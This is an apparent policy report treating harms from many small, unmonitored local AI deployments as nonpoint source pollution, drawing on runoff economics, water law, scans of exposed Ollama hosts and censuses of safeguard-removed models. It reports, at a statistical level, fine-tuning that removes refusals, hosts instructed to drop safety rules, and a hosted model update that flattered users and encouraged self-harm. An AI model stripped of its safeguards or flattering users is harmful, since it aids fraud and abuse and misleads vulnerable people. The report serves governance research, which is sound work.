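# Governing Harms from Many Small, Unmonitored AI Deployments as Nonpoint Source Pollution

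## What is nonpoint source pollution, and why compare small AI deployments to it?

Nonpoint source pollution is water pollution that comes from many scattered places rather than from a pipe. A typical case is the Illinois River, which flows from Arkansas into Oklahoma. In 1961 the river and the lakes downstream were still clear. Now algae cloud the Oklahoma stretch, and hundreds of thousands of tons of chicken farming waste wash along the banks each year. As Sakati recounts in *Reviving Federal Common Law to Remedy Nonpoint Source Pollution* (2025), Oklahoma's attorney general sued Tyson Foods and other Arkansas poultry producers in 2005, and a federal district court found them liable in 2023. One hard question in the case was how much of the damage to attribute to each of the many producers.

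A factory that drains into a river through a pipe is a point source, and an inspector can put a meter on the pipe to measure its discharge. A farm field is a nonpoint source, one of many polluters whose individual discharges nobody can measure at reasonable cost. The inspector can still measure the phosphorus in the river. This gives the ambient level, which is the total where the pollution accumulates, but it doesn't show how much each polluter contributed.

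People who download an AI model and run it on their own computers pose a similar problem for regulators. Each person may cause little or no harm, and no company monitors what the model produces, but the combined volume of fake reviews or scam messages may still be obvious. Economists and lawmakers have spent more than fifty years developing policy instruments for farm runoff, so it is worth asking how many of them would be useful for AI.

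### What the regulator cannot see

In *Uncertainty and Incentives for Nonpoint Pollution Control*, the economist Kathleen Segerson (1985) traced the difficulty of regulating runoff to two gaps in what a regulator knows. A regulator usually cannot afford to monitor what each farm does to hold back its pollution, or how much escapes. Soil and chemicals leave a field across its whole area, so a meter at one spot measures little of them.

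The other gap is chance, because the amount that reaches the stream depends on rain, slope and soil as well as on the farmer. Segerson therefore describes the load in the stream, x, as a random draw whose odds depend on the farmer's effort, a. More effort raises the probability that x stays below some tolerable level but doesn't guarantee it. A careful farmer in a wet spring can send more phosphorus downstream than a careless one in a dry spring.

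Chance can have a large effect on a single reading, as a recent survey of the Gulf of Mexico (which the US government now calls the Gulf of America) shows. Nutrients from the Mississippi feed algae there every summer, and when the algae rot they use up the oxygen near the seabed, which leaves a "dead zone". In June 2026 NOAA, the US ocean and weather agency, forecast a zone of 7,027 square miles, mainly from data on river flow and nutrients. At the end of July the survey ship found a zone of about 1,332 square miles, which NOAA (2026) ranked as the second smallest in 40 years of measurement. A tropical storm had churned the water just before the survey, and according to MarineLink's *Gulf Hypoxic Zone Found to Be Smaller Than Expected* (2026) the ship missed the zone's full extent. The small reading was therefore not evidence that farming practices had improved.

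Of the two gaps, the cost of monitoring emissions is the bigger problem for policy. John Braden and Segerson made this argument in the opening paper of AERE's *The Management of Nonpoint-Source Pollution* (1991), a workshop volume from the association of environmental economists. If a regulator could see each farm's emissions, random weather would matter little, because the regulator could base a charge on the average damage per kilogram. If emissions were invisible but always rose and fell with something visible, such as fertiliser purchases, the regulator could charge for that instead. And if there were only one farm and no random weather, the regulator could work out the farm's emissions by measuring pollution in the river. With runoff, all of these solutions tend to fail together, because there are many farms, the weather varies, and the same amount of fertiliser pollutes more on one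 soil than on another.

Segerson acknowledges that regulators can often identify the likely polluters, even if they cannot determine each one's share. Farms stay where they are, and land has registered owners. Several of the instruments for runoff depend on knowing who the likely polluters are, so it matters whether anyone could compile a comparable list of people who run AI models.

### Why a pollution tax needs a meter

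The textbook remedy for pollution is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges polluters an amount equal to the damage they do. Suppose each kilogram of phosphorus does 10 dollars of harm downstream. Farm A can keep a kilogram out of the river for 4 dollars, and farm B can do so for 15. If both must pay 10 dollars for every kilogram they release, A will clean up and B will pay the tax. That is the right result, since spending 15 dollars to prevent 10 dollars of harm would be a waste.

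The regulator never had to find out what cleaning up costs either farm. Boyd explains in *Water Pollution Taxes* that this is a large part of the tax's appeal, because sources of water pollution vary and their control costs are hard to assess one by one. With a tax, each polluter can compare the price of polluting with its own control costs.

Suppose a farm releases e kilograms of pollution, spends C(e) to keep its release down to that level, and pays a tax of t per kilogram. The farm chooses e to minimize C(e) + t × e, so it cuts its release until preventing the next kilogram would cost t. If t equals the harm that one more kilogram does, the cheapest choice for the farm is also the cheapest for society.

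The bill is t times e, so nobody can calculate it without measuring e. An estimate does not help if it assigns the same e to every farm of a given size, because farm A's bill then stays the same whether or not A spends its 4 dollars. Splitting the bill for the river's damage equally among the farms fails too. If a hundred farms share it, A spends 4 dollars to prevent 10 dollars of harm and gets only ten cents of that back. A will sensibly leave the effort to its neighbours, which economists call free-riding. A legal limit on each farm's discharge has the same measurement problem, since an inspector who cannot measure the discharge cannot show that anyone exceeded the limit.

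Regulators are left with indirect instruments. In Braden and Segerson's AERE paper, some of these are taxes or rules on what the polluter uses, and others are taxes or liability that depend on the ambient level of pollution. Braden and Segerson expected any one of these to be an imperfect substitute for a tax on metered emissions. They also thought that policymakers, who were already combining several instruments, might be ahead of theorists, who had almost always studied one at a time. Eight years later, in *Economics of Water Quality Protection From Nonpoint Sources*, Ribaudo, Horan and Smith (1999) judged that the information needed for an economically efficient policy is "almost always lacking".

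### How American law divides the problem

The US Clean Water Act of 1972 regulates pollution from pipes differently from pollution from fields. Under section 301, nobody may discharge a pollutant from a point source without a permit. The Act defines a point source as "any discernible, confined and discrete conveyance", such as a pipe, a ditch or a tunnel. Every other source is a nonpoint source, according to *Basic Information about Nonpoint Source (NPS) Pollution* from the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which administers the Act. In *Pacific Coast Fed'n of Fishermen's Ass'ns, Inc. v. Adam Nickels*, a federal appeals court again called this distinction an "organizational paradigm" of the Act.

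The legal distinction between point and nonpoint sources does not quite match the scientific one. The Federal Judicial Center notes that scientists consider any localised and highly concentrated discharge a point source. Congress defined the term differently, and after 1972 it changed the definition in farmers' favour. According to amendment notes reprinted by CustomsMobile, it excluded water returning from irrigated fields in 1977 and agricultural stormwater in 1987. Large feedlots do count as point sources. A ditch that carries irrigation water off a farm may therefore be a point source in the scientific sense but a nonpoint source in law. The legal category of nonpoint pollution includes both pollution that is hard to measure and pollution that Congress preferred not to put under permits.

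For runoff, the Act leaves most decisions to the states. Section 319 offers them grants and encouragement, but Sakati cites a 1990 ruling that it does not require them to penalise polluters who ignore good practice. Section 303 requires a state to set a "total maximum daily load" for each water body that falls short of its quality standards. This is a limit on the pollutant from all sources combined. But courts have held that the Act does not oblige states to regulate nonpoint sources to meet that limit, so a water body can have a target for its ambient pollution level that no particular farmer has to help meet.

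Much pollution remains. EPA's *National Water Quality Inventory* (2024) reports excessive phosphorus in 42% of the country's river and stream miles and 45% of its lakes, based on surveys from 2017 to 2019. EPA's *National River and Streams Assessment 2018-19 Key Findings* rates 44% of river and stream miles as poor for nitrogen. The same survey rates 47% of the miles as being in poor biological condition, based on the insects, snails and worms on the riverbed, and estimates that about a fifth of those miles could improve if their nutrient levels improved. The five-year average size of the Gulf dead zone is 3,745 square miles, which Marine Technology News (2026) puts at almost twice the official goal for 2035. Iowa, a farming state, lists more than 700 impaired waters in its 2026 draft, and KJAN's *New state report lists more than 700 impaired waters in Iowa* quotes state officials who call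 the number "relatively stable" between 2014 and 2024.

These figures describe the condition of the water, whatever the cause, so they give no exact share for runoff. But states report to EPA that nonpoint pollution is the leading remaining cause of their water quality problems. Sakati repeats the more precise claim that it makes up half of all water pollution, but that claim comes from a 2020 think-tank article and deserves less weight.

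### Models that run on private machines

An AI language model is a very large file of numbers, called parameters or weights, which are adjusted during training until the model gives useful answers. Most people never handle the file. They send questions to a company's servers and get answers back. The company can keep a log, refuse a request or close an account. Because every answer passes through an outlet the company controls, a hosted model is a fair counterpart to the factory with its pipe.

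The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model file itself. Anyone can then download, run and change it, and the developer cannot recall the copies. One common change is fine-tuning, a short round of further training on new examples, which costs a tiny fraction of what the original training cost. Fine-tuning can teach a model the vocabulary of Danish tax law or stop it from refusing dangerous or abusive requests. Another common change is compression, which usually means storing each of the model's numbers, or parameters, less precisely. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 16 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter and about 4 gigabytes at 4 bits. The smaller version answers somewhat less well, but it fits on an ordinary laptop. A model made from another in these ways is called a derivative.

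Running a model locally then takes a free program and a few minutes. The program loads the file and generates answers on the user's own machine, without an internet connection or a log that anyone else can read. In this report, a small deployment is a model that a person or small organisation runs this way, on their own or rented hardware, with no provider watching. Such deployments are hard to count for much the same reason that they are hard to regulate.

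The parts pair up roughly as follows. A redistributor is an account that repackages other people's models into formats that run on ordinary computers.

| Farm runoff | Small AI deployments |
|---|---|
| Farm | Deployer (the person or organisation running the model) |
| Fertiliser | Model weights |
| Fertiliser maker and dealer | Model developer and redistributor |
| Runoff from one field | Harmful output from one machine |
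| Weather and terrain | Who receives the output, and how they react |
| River | Affected public |
| Ambient level | Total harm, where anyone can measure it |

Both information gaps also exist for small AI deployments. Outsiders can't see what a model on a private laptop writes, and the same scam message may fool no one or ruin a dozen people, depending on who opens it. The input is also useful in both cases. Fertiliser that a crop absorbs doesn't pollute, and a local model that sorts its owner's letters harms nobody (and keeps the letters private, which a hosted model does not). A sensible policy would target only fertiliser runoff or harmful AI output.

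The analogy is weaker on intent. Farmers don't want phosphorus in the river and would keep it on the field if that cost nothing, whereas someone who runs a model to write scam messages intends the harm. A leaflet on good practice won't stop the scammer, though it may help a shop owner whose badly configured chatbot gives customers false advice.

### Earlier pollution analogies

Lawyers have borrowed from pollution law to address digital harms before. Froomkin (2015), in *Regulating Mass Surveillance as Privacy Pollution*, treats mass surveillance as an externality, a cost imposed on the people being watched. The proposed remedy draws on the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969, which requires impact statements for environmentally sensitive projects. Froomkin would require anyone planning mass surveillance in public spaces to publish a similar notice, and would expose them to lawsuits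 if it is incomplete. Froomkin would start with disclosure because so little is known about how to measure the harm.

In *Data Pollution*, Ben-Shahar (2018) argues that privacy is the wrong focus. When Facebook's user data helped to spread false political advertisements, the harm extended to the whole electorate, not just the people in the database. Ben-Shahar adapts three instruments to harms of this kind: limits on what data companies may collect and use, a tax on data collection, and liability for spills equal to their social cost, with compulsory insurance. The article acknowledges that limits would also reduce the benefits of data and stifle innovation. It also concedes that cleaning up spilled data is largely impossible, which is just as true of published model weights.

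The closest comparison to AI is with PFAS, the persistent industrial compounds known as forever chemicals. The Center for Humane Technology's *Forever Chemicals, Forever Consequences* makes this comparison in conversation with Rob Bilott, a lawyer who has fought PFAS makers for nearly three decades. The 2026 essay *What if AI systems are the forever chemicals of our time?* develops it further. The essay predicts that some AI harms will build up at low doses in people who can't be individually identified, and that better measurement will not settle the dispute over what to do. It also acknowledges limits to the comparison. The list of chemicals to regulate is reasonably finite, while AI models multiply and a small tweak can change how safe one is. Rules on systems that produce text and images also raise free-expression concerns that rules on solvents do not.

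According to the essay, any analogy for AI implies a view about who should be in charge of it. Comparisons with nuclear weapons, for instance, favour control by a few experts with security clearance. The runoff analogy favours a focus on suppliers, common practices and total harm rather than on individual culprits. That suits harms that are small and numerous, but it is a poor guide to the single deployer who does something catastrophic, for which a police investigation is a more natural model.

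In most of these earlier analogies, the polluter is an identifiable organization, such as an intelligence agency, Facebook, or DuPont. A regulator could require any of them to file reports or pay charges. The tools for governing polluters too numerous to monitor come from agricultural economics and water law, while the evidence on small AI deployments comes from studies of model downloads and misuse. Applying these tools to AI requires combining separate literatures, and we would need new evidence that an instrument that works for farms would also work for AI run on laptops.

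## How many AI deployments run unmonitored, and who supplies their models?

Nobody knows how many people run AI models on their own machines. A company that hosts a model can count its accounts, but a developer who publishes one can see, at best, how often people download it. The developer also cannot monitor how people use the model, according to a public-radio report from WYSU (2026). *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) lists this among the reasons the risks of open-weight models are hard even to study.

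Researchers have had to rely on indirect evidence from machines whose owners left them open to the internet and from the public websites where people share models.

### A scan for exposed machines

Ollama is a free program for running open-weight models. By default, it accepts requests only from the computer it runs on. Owners can change one setting to use the model from another computer, but this may also let anyone on the internet send it requests. Outsiders can find and count the machines exposed this way.

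The security researchers at SentinelLABS worked with Censys, a company that scans the internet for connected devices. Their report, *Silent Brothers*, published in early 2026, covers 293 days of scanning and 7.23 million observations of 175,108 hosts (machines that answer at an internet address) in 130 countries.

Most of these hosts were not around for long. Thirty-six percent appeared only once and made up less than 1% of all observations. Another 13%, or about 23,000 hosts, appeared more than 100 times each and accounted for nearly 76% of observations. A regulator interested in machines that run month after month would therefore have about 23,000 hosts to consider rather than all 175,000.

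A large share of the machines are on ordinary internet connections, where no cloud company can switch them off, though how many are in people's homes depends on how one sorts them. By type of network, 56% of hosts were on fixed-line telecom networks, which include household internet providers. When SentinelLABS grouped the same hosts into broader tiers, telecom and residential networks had 32%, the same share as the big cloud companies. SentinelLABS considers both the 56% and 32% figures accurate.

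Between 16% and 19% of hosts, depending on the method, fitted no category, and SentinelLABS describes nearly a fifth of the infrastructure as anonymous. Anyone drawing up a roster (a list of the parties known to belong to the group that causes a diffuse harm) would find even more owners unidentified, because the researchers could not name the owners of hosts they labeled "residential" either. Laptops have no ownership register comparable to the one for farmland. Only the internet provider can match an address to a customer, so even a friendly notice to the owner would have to go through the provider.

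SentinelLABS also found that over 48% of the hosts advertised tool calling, which lets a model trigger other software, for instance to run code or query a database. It rates tool calling on a machine without a password as the most severe risk it found, because a stranger could then do more than generate text. The 48% figure includes every host that advertised tool calling, whether or not its owner had connected any tools.

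Signs of bad intent were rare. SentinelLABS found at least 201 hosts, about one in a thousand, with standard instructions telling the model to drop its safety rules. The full number is unknown because many hosts don't reveal their instructions. In an earlier exercise, Censys asked exposed models what their purpose was. Many of the answers were stock lines about being a helpful assistant, and quite a few mentioned helping with mental health.

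### What the scan misses and what it overcounts

The scan can't find machines that keep Ollama's default settings, have no internet connection, or run some other program. It counts only users who changed a setting, perhaps by mistake, and nobody knows what fraction of all users they are. They are also unlikely to be representative. Someone who runs a model to write scam messages has no reason to open it to strangers, so the scan is probably worst at finding the deployments a regulator most wants to find.

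Even among exposed machines, the count depends on which ports a scan checks. Programs listen for requests on numbered ports, and Ollama has a default one. Censys checks all 65,535 ports and found over 25% of Ollama installations on a port other than the default. A scan of only the default port would have missed them.

The total may also be too high. Censys' *Ollama Drama* (2025) reports 21,100 hosts on one day in September 2025. More than half were in one Amazon network, where over 70% of hosts offered 49 or more services. At Hetzner, the next largest network, no host offered more than 26. Censys concluded that many of the Amazon machines were honeypots, decoys that security researchers set up to attract and study attackers. After Censys removed every host with more than 45 services, about 10,600 remained. Only 1,500 of those replied to at least one of two simple questions, though some of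 the others may just have been slow.

The counts of 10,600 and 175,108 probably differ mostly because they cover different lengths of time. The larger count includes every host that appeared at any point in nearly ten months, even for an afternoon. Household internet addresses also change now and then, so the same computer can be counted as several hosts. The 7.23 million observations over 293 days average about 25,000 a day. If the scanners logged each host roughly once a day, which would fit the figures for the persistent hosts, that is close to the 21,100 hosts Censys found before removing decoys. If half of the 25,000 were decoys too, there would be some 12,000 real exposed machines on a typical day. This calculation is rough, but it suggests that far fewer than 175,000 exposed machines are running at any one time.

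The person using an exposed machine may also not be its owner. SentinelLABS points out that a spammer can send requests to somebody else's computer and collect the output while the owner pays for the electricity. A rule that holds owners responsible for whatever their machines produce would sometimes punish the victim, much like fining a farmer for waste that a stranger dumped in his ditch.

### How capable are the models on these machines?

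The best open-weight models are a few months behind the best closed ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the delay by taking an open model's score on a combined index of tests and looking up when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026 the leading open model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached the same score 93 days earlier. The leading American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

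Other measurements give longer delays. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page lists an average of four months for general ability, as of May 2026, but six to seven months for hacking and other cyber skills, as of October. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found a delay of four to seven months in cyber skills for GLM-5.2, a Chinese model released in June 2026, compared with six to ten months for earlier open models. CAISI, its American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "significantly less capable" in cyber than the strongest closed American models.

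The estimated delay also depends on the test. The LessWrong post *How far behind are open models?* compared 17 benchmarks and found that open models were four to six months behind on those with public questions and eight to ten months behind on those with private questions. This may be because developers of open models tune them to the public tests, in which case the private tests are the better guide.

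These figures are all for the largest open models, which few people can run at home. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, so even compressed to 4 bits per parameter it would take up about 550 gigabytes. In the Censys snapshot, about 87% of the running models were smaller than 10 gigabytes. On the hosts that SentinelLABS observed, the most common size was 8 to 14 billion parameters, usually compressed to 4 bits.

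For a small deployment, the more relevant comparison is between the frontier and models that fit on one computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI estimated that a single top gaming graphics card, at under 2,500 dollars, could run models that matched the world's best from 6 to 12 months earlier. It added that the real delay might be somewhat longer, because developers are more likely to optimise small models for particular benchmarks. A year later, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) still showed a gap, with the best model for one graphics card 23 points below the top of a widely used index and the best model that fits on one server ten points below.

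Many people don't run the newest models. According to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), no model released in 2026 had reached the 25 most downloaded by August. A typical small deployment may therefore be a year or more behind the frontier. This lag is some reassurance about sophisticated cyberattacks, but much less about fake reviews and scam emails, which models were writing fluently well before 2025.

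### Where the models come from

Most of the exposed machines ran the same few models, even though they were spread over 4,032 separate networks. Meta's Llama family was the most common, followed by Alibaba's Qwen2 and Google's Gemma 2. SentinelLABS found the same order whether it counted observations, hosts or days. One compressed format appeared on 48% of hosts.

SentinelLABS calls this a "governance inversion". Responsibility for how a model is used is spread across thousands of homes and server cupboards, while nearly everybody depends on a handful of developers for models. Kembery predicted the spread in a Cambridge dissertation, *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (2024), which argued that AI would move towards smaller, less visible models outside the big data centres. *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (Cen, Gailmard and colleagues, 2026) describes the same combination across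 the industry, with control concentrated among suppliers and risk growing among users.

Data from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models, also suggests that supply is concentrated. Constellation Research quotes the company's August 2026 report, which counted 151,448 derivatives of Qwen models and 82,506 of Google's. People were adding 180 to 210 Qwen derivatives a day. The third-largest source was a community account that publishes compressed and ready-to-train versions of other people's models. Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models* likewise found that fine-tuning was concentrated on base models from five makers, even as many more organisations released their own.

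Alibaba reports larger numbers. It told Fortune (2026) that Qwen had more than 300,000 derivatives and 3 billion downloads in six months. Those numbers may include other websites. The Hugging Face count is safer to use because it doesn't come from the company whose success it measures.

Concentrated supply helps a regulator only if the regulator has some authority over the suppliers. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) found that Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and have since extended their lead. Hugging Face (2026) puts the Chinese share of downloads over the past year at 41%. An American or European rule for model developers would not directly bind the makers of the most popular starting point for derivative models, but it could still apply to the websites that distribute them.

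Downloads are even more concentrated than derivatives. The AI Wire reports that 1.5% of Hugging Face's repositories (pages that each hold a model's files) receive 99.2% of all downloads. About 200 models account for nearly half of all downloads, according to figures in the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*.

These numbers are only limited evidence about small deployments. Models with under a billion parameters account for 83% of all-time downloads, and few people would use anything that small as a chatbot. A program may download the same file each time it starts on a new cloud server, so one user can generate thousands of downloads. The popularity of a few files also does not necessarily mean that a few companies supply the models, since Hugging Face attributes about half of all downloads to models from individuals and from groups with no clear home country.

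### Models with their safeguards removed

Most people who run open models do so for ordinary reasons. In the developer survey that Mozilla reports, 79% used open models, and half of all respondents used both open and closed ones. Regulators worry more about a small part of the supply, the versions of models that no longer refuse dangerous requests. Developers usually train their models to refuse such requests, and other people then publish these versions. Two studies have tried to count them on Hugging Face.

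Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, searched Hugging Face for keywords suggesting that a model had been made less safe, and found 8,608 repositories from 1,303 accounts by September 2025. This was about 0.4% of the more than 2 million models on the site at the time. The repositories had at least 43.1 million downloads in total, not much more than the 38.4 million for one popular, unmodified Qwen model. The keywords included "roleplay", so the count probably includes some models that had not been made less safe.

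Sokhansanj tested whether the labels matched the models' behavior by giving 50 harmful requests to 20 of the modified models and five unmodified ones. On average, the modified models complied with 80.0% of the requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2%. Model size made no consistent difference, so a person with a cheap computer can get a model that is about as compliant as a much larger one.

Five accounts served 60.6% of the downloads that Sokhansanj could track, and twenty served 85.8%. (The abstract says "top 5%" where the results say top five. Five per cent would be 65 accounts, which can't have a smaller share than the top twenty.)

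In a larger census covering January 2024 to early March 2026, the security firm 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models with their safeguards removed and 8,164 repackaged copies, most of them compressed to run on ordinary computers (*Uncensored Open-weight Models*, 2026). About 89 new originals appeared each month until November 2025, and about 338 a month afterwards.

The originals came from at least 1,055 accounts, 61% of which had published only one. At least 1,011 accounts published copies, but three of them made 52% of the copies. Those three may be only two groups, because one describes itself as part of the same team as the largest. The largest account has converted more than 26,000 models of all kinds, only 6% of which had their safeguards removed, so it appears to run a general conversion service that includes these models.

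On GitHub, a code-sharing website, 10a Labs also found 1,643 applications that use or recommend such models. It classed 411 of them (25%) as explicitly malicious, meaning they were built for purposes such as fraud or malware. Supply was concentrated here too, as one model family was behind 30% of the applications, and 43% mentioned Ollama, which has its own registry, an online catalogue where users can download models by name. New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. Because this rise began before the jump in new originals, 10a Labs concluded that easy access matters more to application builders than the number of models available.

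10a Labs put the other 75% in an "ambiguous" category, which included general chatbots and document-processing tools. It put none of the 1,643 applications in a harmless category, so the "ambiguous" label does not make an application suspect. Each application in this count is published code, and nobody knows how many people run it.

### How far to trust the counts

10a Labs searched for models by keyword and found 17,727 repositories. GPT-5 sorted them in a single pass into categories such as original, copy or false hit, and discarded about 30% as false hits. No person checked its answers against a hand-labelled sample, and 10a Labs acknowledges that it measured neither precision (the share of flagged items that belong in a category) nor recall (the share of items belonging in a category that were flagged).

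Errors of this kind can change a total substantially. Suppose that only 300 of the 1,643 applications were truly malicious, and that the classifier caught them all but flagged 8% of the rest by mistake. It would report about 407, almost exactly the published number, but the real share would be 18% instead of 25%. It is just as possible that the classifier missed malicious applications and the published number is too low.

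Classifiers can vary widely. Sokhansanj labelled 300 model answers by hand and compared the labels with those from five language models. Exact agreement ranged from 57.3% for the worst model to 99.3% for GPT-5. The GPT-5 result is encouraging for 10a Labs, which also used that model, but judging whether a model complied with a request, as Sokhansanj did, is probably easier than judging what a piece of software is for.

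The finding that a few accounts dominate is more reliable than the totals. If the classifier makes mistakes at about the same rate for every account, each account's share hardly changes. The two studies used different methods but found the same account in first place, with 18.5% of all repositories in Sokhansanj's data and 36% of the copies in the 10a Labs census. Neither study covers private websites or direct sharing between users, where supply might be less concentrated.

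### Why copies outlast the original

In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, one of its hosted models, and restored the previous version after the update turned out to flatter users and encourage self-harm. Casper and colleagues contrast this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with over 3 million downloads a month. If someone found a similar fault in that model, OpenAI could publish a corrected version but could not recall the copies people had already downloaded.

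Repackaging makes these models even harder to withdraw. 10a Labs found an average of 2.4 copies of each original model with its safeguards removed, and some producers' models had many more. Other accounts had made about 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 originals, or more than nine each. If Hugging Face deleted that producer's account, the copies would remain available under other names, in other formats and, in some cases, on other registries.

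Something like this has already happened to the second-largest account in the census, a redistributor that had published 936 copies. After 10a Labs finished collecting data, the account and its models disappeared from Hugging Face. 10a Labs reports that copies of the models still exist elsewhere, which is good evidence that removal is incomplete, but it doesn't say how many of the 936 a user could still find.

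10a Labs points out that action against the three big redistributors would affect more of the supply than action against any three producers. But much of the redistributors' work is automated, and others could take it up. Any control on suppliers is also limited in what it could achieve because a model file, unlike a farmer's fertiliser, doesn't have to be replaced each season. A person who has downloaded one needs the supplier again only if they want a better model.

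## Which AI harms behave like runoff, and can their total be measured?

Since nobody can count small deployments or recall the models they run, a regulator may have to start by measuring the total harm, much as a water authority starts by measuring the phosphorus in a lake. This works better for harms that resemble farm runoff, such as thousands of machine-written articles cluttering search results, than for a single attack that shuts down a hospital's computers.

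### Five tests for a runoff-like harm

An AI harm resembles runoff to the extent that it passes these tests:

1. Many people contribute, and each adds only a little.
2. The damage depends on the sum of their contributions.
3. Observing each person's contribution would cost too much.
4. The harm is a by-product of something people do for another reason.
5. There is a bounded place, such as a lake, where someone can measure the total.

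Phosphorus from farms passes all five tests. If a handful of farms did most of the damage, a regulator could inspect them, and if their discharges were cheap to observe, an ordinary pollution tax would work. The harm being a by-product matters because people who cause harm without wanting to may accept a cheap way to avoid it. Without a bounded place, there is no ambient level to measure.

| Test | Sexual deepfakes | Fraud | Low-quality machine-written text | One severe cyber or biological attack |
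|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many small contributors | Yes | Partly, since gangs also operate at scale | Yes | No, one is enough |
| Damage depends on the sum | Mostly no | Mostly no | Yes | No |
| Contributions too costly to observe | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, until the attack |
| By-product, not an aim | No | No | Mostly yes | No |
| Bounded place to measure the total | Partly, through hotlines | Partly, through complaint statistics | Yes for one website, no for the whole web | No |

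Low-quality AI text behaves most like runoff. A single machine-written article does almost no damage, and the time people waste on such articles is a side effect of someone filling a website with them to attract visitors or earn advertising money.

The contributors also seem to be numerous and small. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) groups websites by how well other sites link to them. The two least-connected groups held 70.5% of pages in August 2026 and accounted for 78.8% of the increase in machine-written text since December 2021. These groups consist largely of small businesses, local organisations and personal sites. They include a Louisville dog-walking service and a Swedish rabbit breeder, though the breeder may well write without AI.

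Machine-written text isn't necessarily bad. If a dog-walking service uses a model to tidy up its price list, nobody is worse off. Counting machine-written pages is therefore more like counting fertiliser sales than measuring phosphorus in the river.

The damage may not rise in proportion to the amount of text either. A volunteer moderator who can check 100 submissions a week can keep up with 90, but at 110 the backlog grows every week. Paz (2025) argues more generally in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* that AI can cause harm through interactions between models, institutions and users even when no single part is a problem. Paz gives no data, but the moderator's backlog is a plausible example.

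Deepfakes and fraud mostly fail the test about the sum. A fake sexual image harms the person in it, and a scam harms the pensioner who loses her savings, however many other cases there are. Deepfakes also do some collective damage. *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026), from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds abuse images online and gets them removed, describes a "deepfake defence" in which offenders claim that genuine evidence of abuse is AI-generated. That claim becomes easier to believe as fakes become more common.

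### When the harm is the aim

The usual economic argument for taxing runoff depends on polluters having a cheap way to do less harm. A farmer can reduce runoff and keep earning, but a scammer's income comes from the harm itself, so the argument doesn't carry over to scams.

The goal also differs, because a tax on phosphorus deliberately leaves some of it in the river, while governments aim to eliminate child abuse imagery entirely. Britain has made it a crime to adapt or distribute AI models designed to produce such images, according to *AI-generated child sexual abuse images in first half of 2026* (2026).

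Measuring AI harms also differs from measuring phosphorus because people who intend harm try to avoid detection. The IWF reports that AI-generated abuse images often look deliberately imperfect, to imitate amateur photographs. If fewer fakes are detected, a regulator can't easily tell whether offenders are making fewer or hiding them better.

Intent can vary along the supply chain, though. For the largest redistributor in the 10a Labs census, which converts models of all kinds, sexual deepfakes are probably an unwanted by-product. The runoff comparison can therefore be useful for the people who supplied a model even when it fails for the person who used it to make a deepfake. Rules for websites that host the images are another option, since they can help the victim even if nobody finds the maker.

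### Rare disasters give no warning reading

Suppose 100,000 people each run a model, and each deployment has a one-in-a-million chance per year of leading to a disaster, such as an epidemic from an engineered virus. The chance that a particular deployment causes no disaster is 0.999999. If the deployments are independent, the chance that none of them does is 0.999999 multiplied by itself 100,000 times, or about 90.5%. So:

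chance of at least one disaster = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)^100,000 ≈ 9.5%

This risk is alarmingly high for a group in which each deployment is almost perfectly safe. It adds up across deployments, as runoff does across farms, and would be about 18% for 200,000 of them. But a regulator who counts disasters in the original group will record zero in nine years out of ten, the same count as if there were no risk.

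Even a long record would help little. Suppose a new rule halves each deployment's risk, so that the yearly chance of a disaster falls to 4.9%. The chance of getting through ten years without one is then 61%, compared with 37% without the rule. A decade without a disaster is therefore weak evidence that the rule works, and policymakers would need an answer much sooner.

Lakes usually get somewhat worse before they get very bad, so an official who measures them every summer can act in time. AI use that could cause an epidemic gives officials no intermediate level of harm to measure. They could in principle count near misses instead, but nobody records the ones that happen on private laptops.

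The 9.5% figure also assumes that the deployments are independent. Many small deployments run the same few models, so one newly discovered way to misuse a model could work on every deployment that runs it. For the same average risk, this correlation makes a year with at least one disaster less likely and a year with several more likely, but it doesn't make the ambient reading more useful.

Estimates of such risks rest on judgement instead. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, showing them one another's reasoning between rounds. On average, the experts gave a 21.5% chance that dangerous AI capabilities would cause a catastrophe within five years, for instance one with more than a million deaths or 100 billion dollars of losses. Saeri and colleagues note that these figures summarise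 belief and are not calibrated frequencies. They may be a good reason for precautions, but they cannot support a charge on the measured total.

### Correcting for an imperfect detector

For harms that do build up, someone still has to measure the total. A chemist can measure phosphorus in a water sample directly, but researchers measuring machine-written text mostly rely on detectors, programs that estimate from the wording whether a model wrote a passage.

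Detectors make two kinds of mistake. Sensitivity, another name for recall, is the share of machine-written texts that a detector correctly flags, and specificity is the share of human-written texts that it correctly leaves alone. The flagged texts are a mixture of correct detections and false alarms:

flagged share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

Rearranging this gives the correction:

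true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Suppose a detector with 90% sensitivity flags 12% of the pages on a website. If its specificity is 95%, the true share is 0.07 / 0.85, or 8.2%. If its specificity is 90%, the true share is 0.02 / 0.80, or 2.5%, and about 98 of every 120 flagged pages are false alarms. At 88% specificity, all the flagged pages could be false alarms.

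A change in the true share is easier to measure than the share itself. The table shows what happens if the same detector flags 20% of pages a year later.

| Flagged share | True share at 95% specificity | True share at 90% specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 12% in the first year | 8.2% | 2.5% |
| 20% in the second year | 17.6% | 12.5% |
| Increase | 9.4 points | 10 points |

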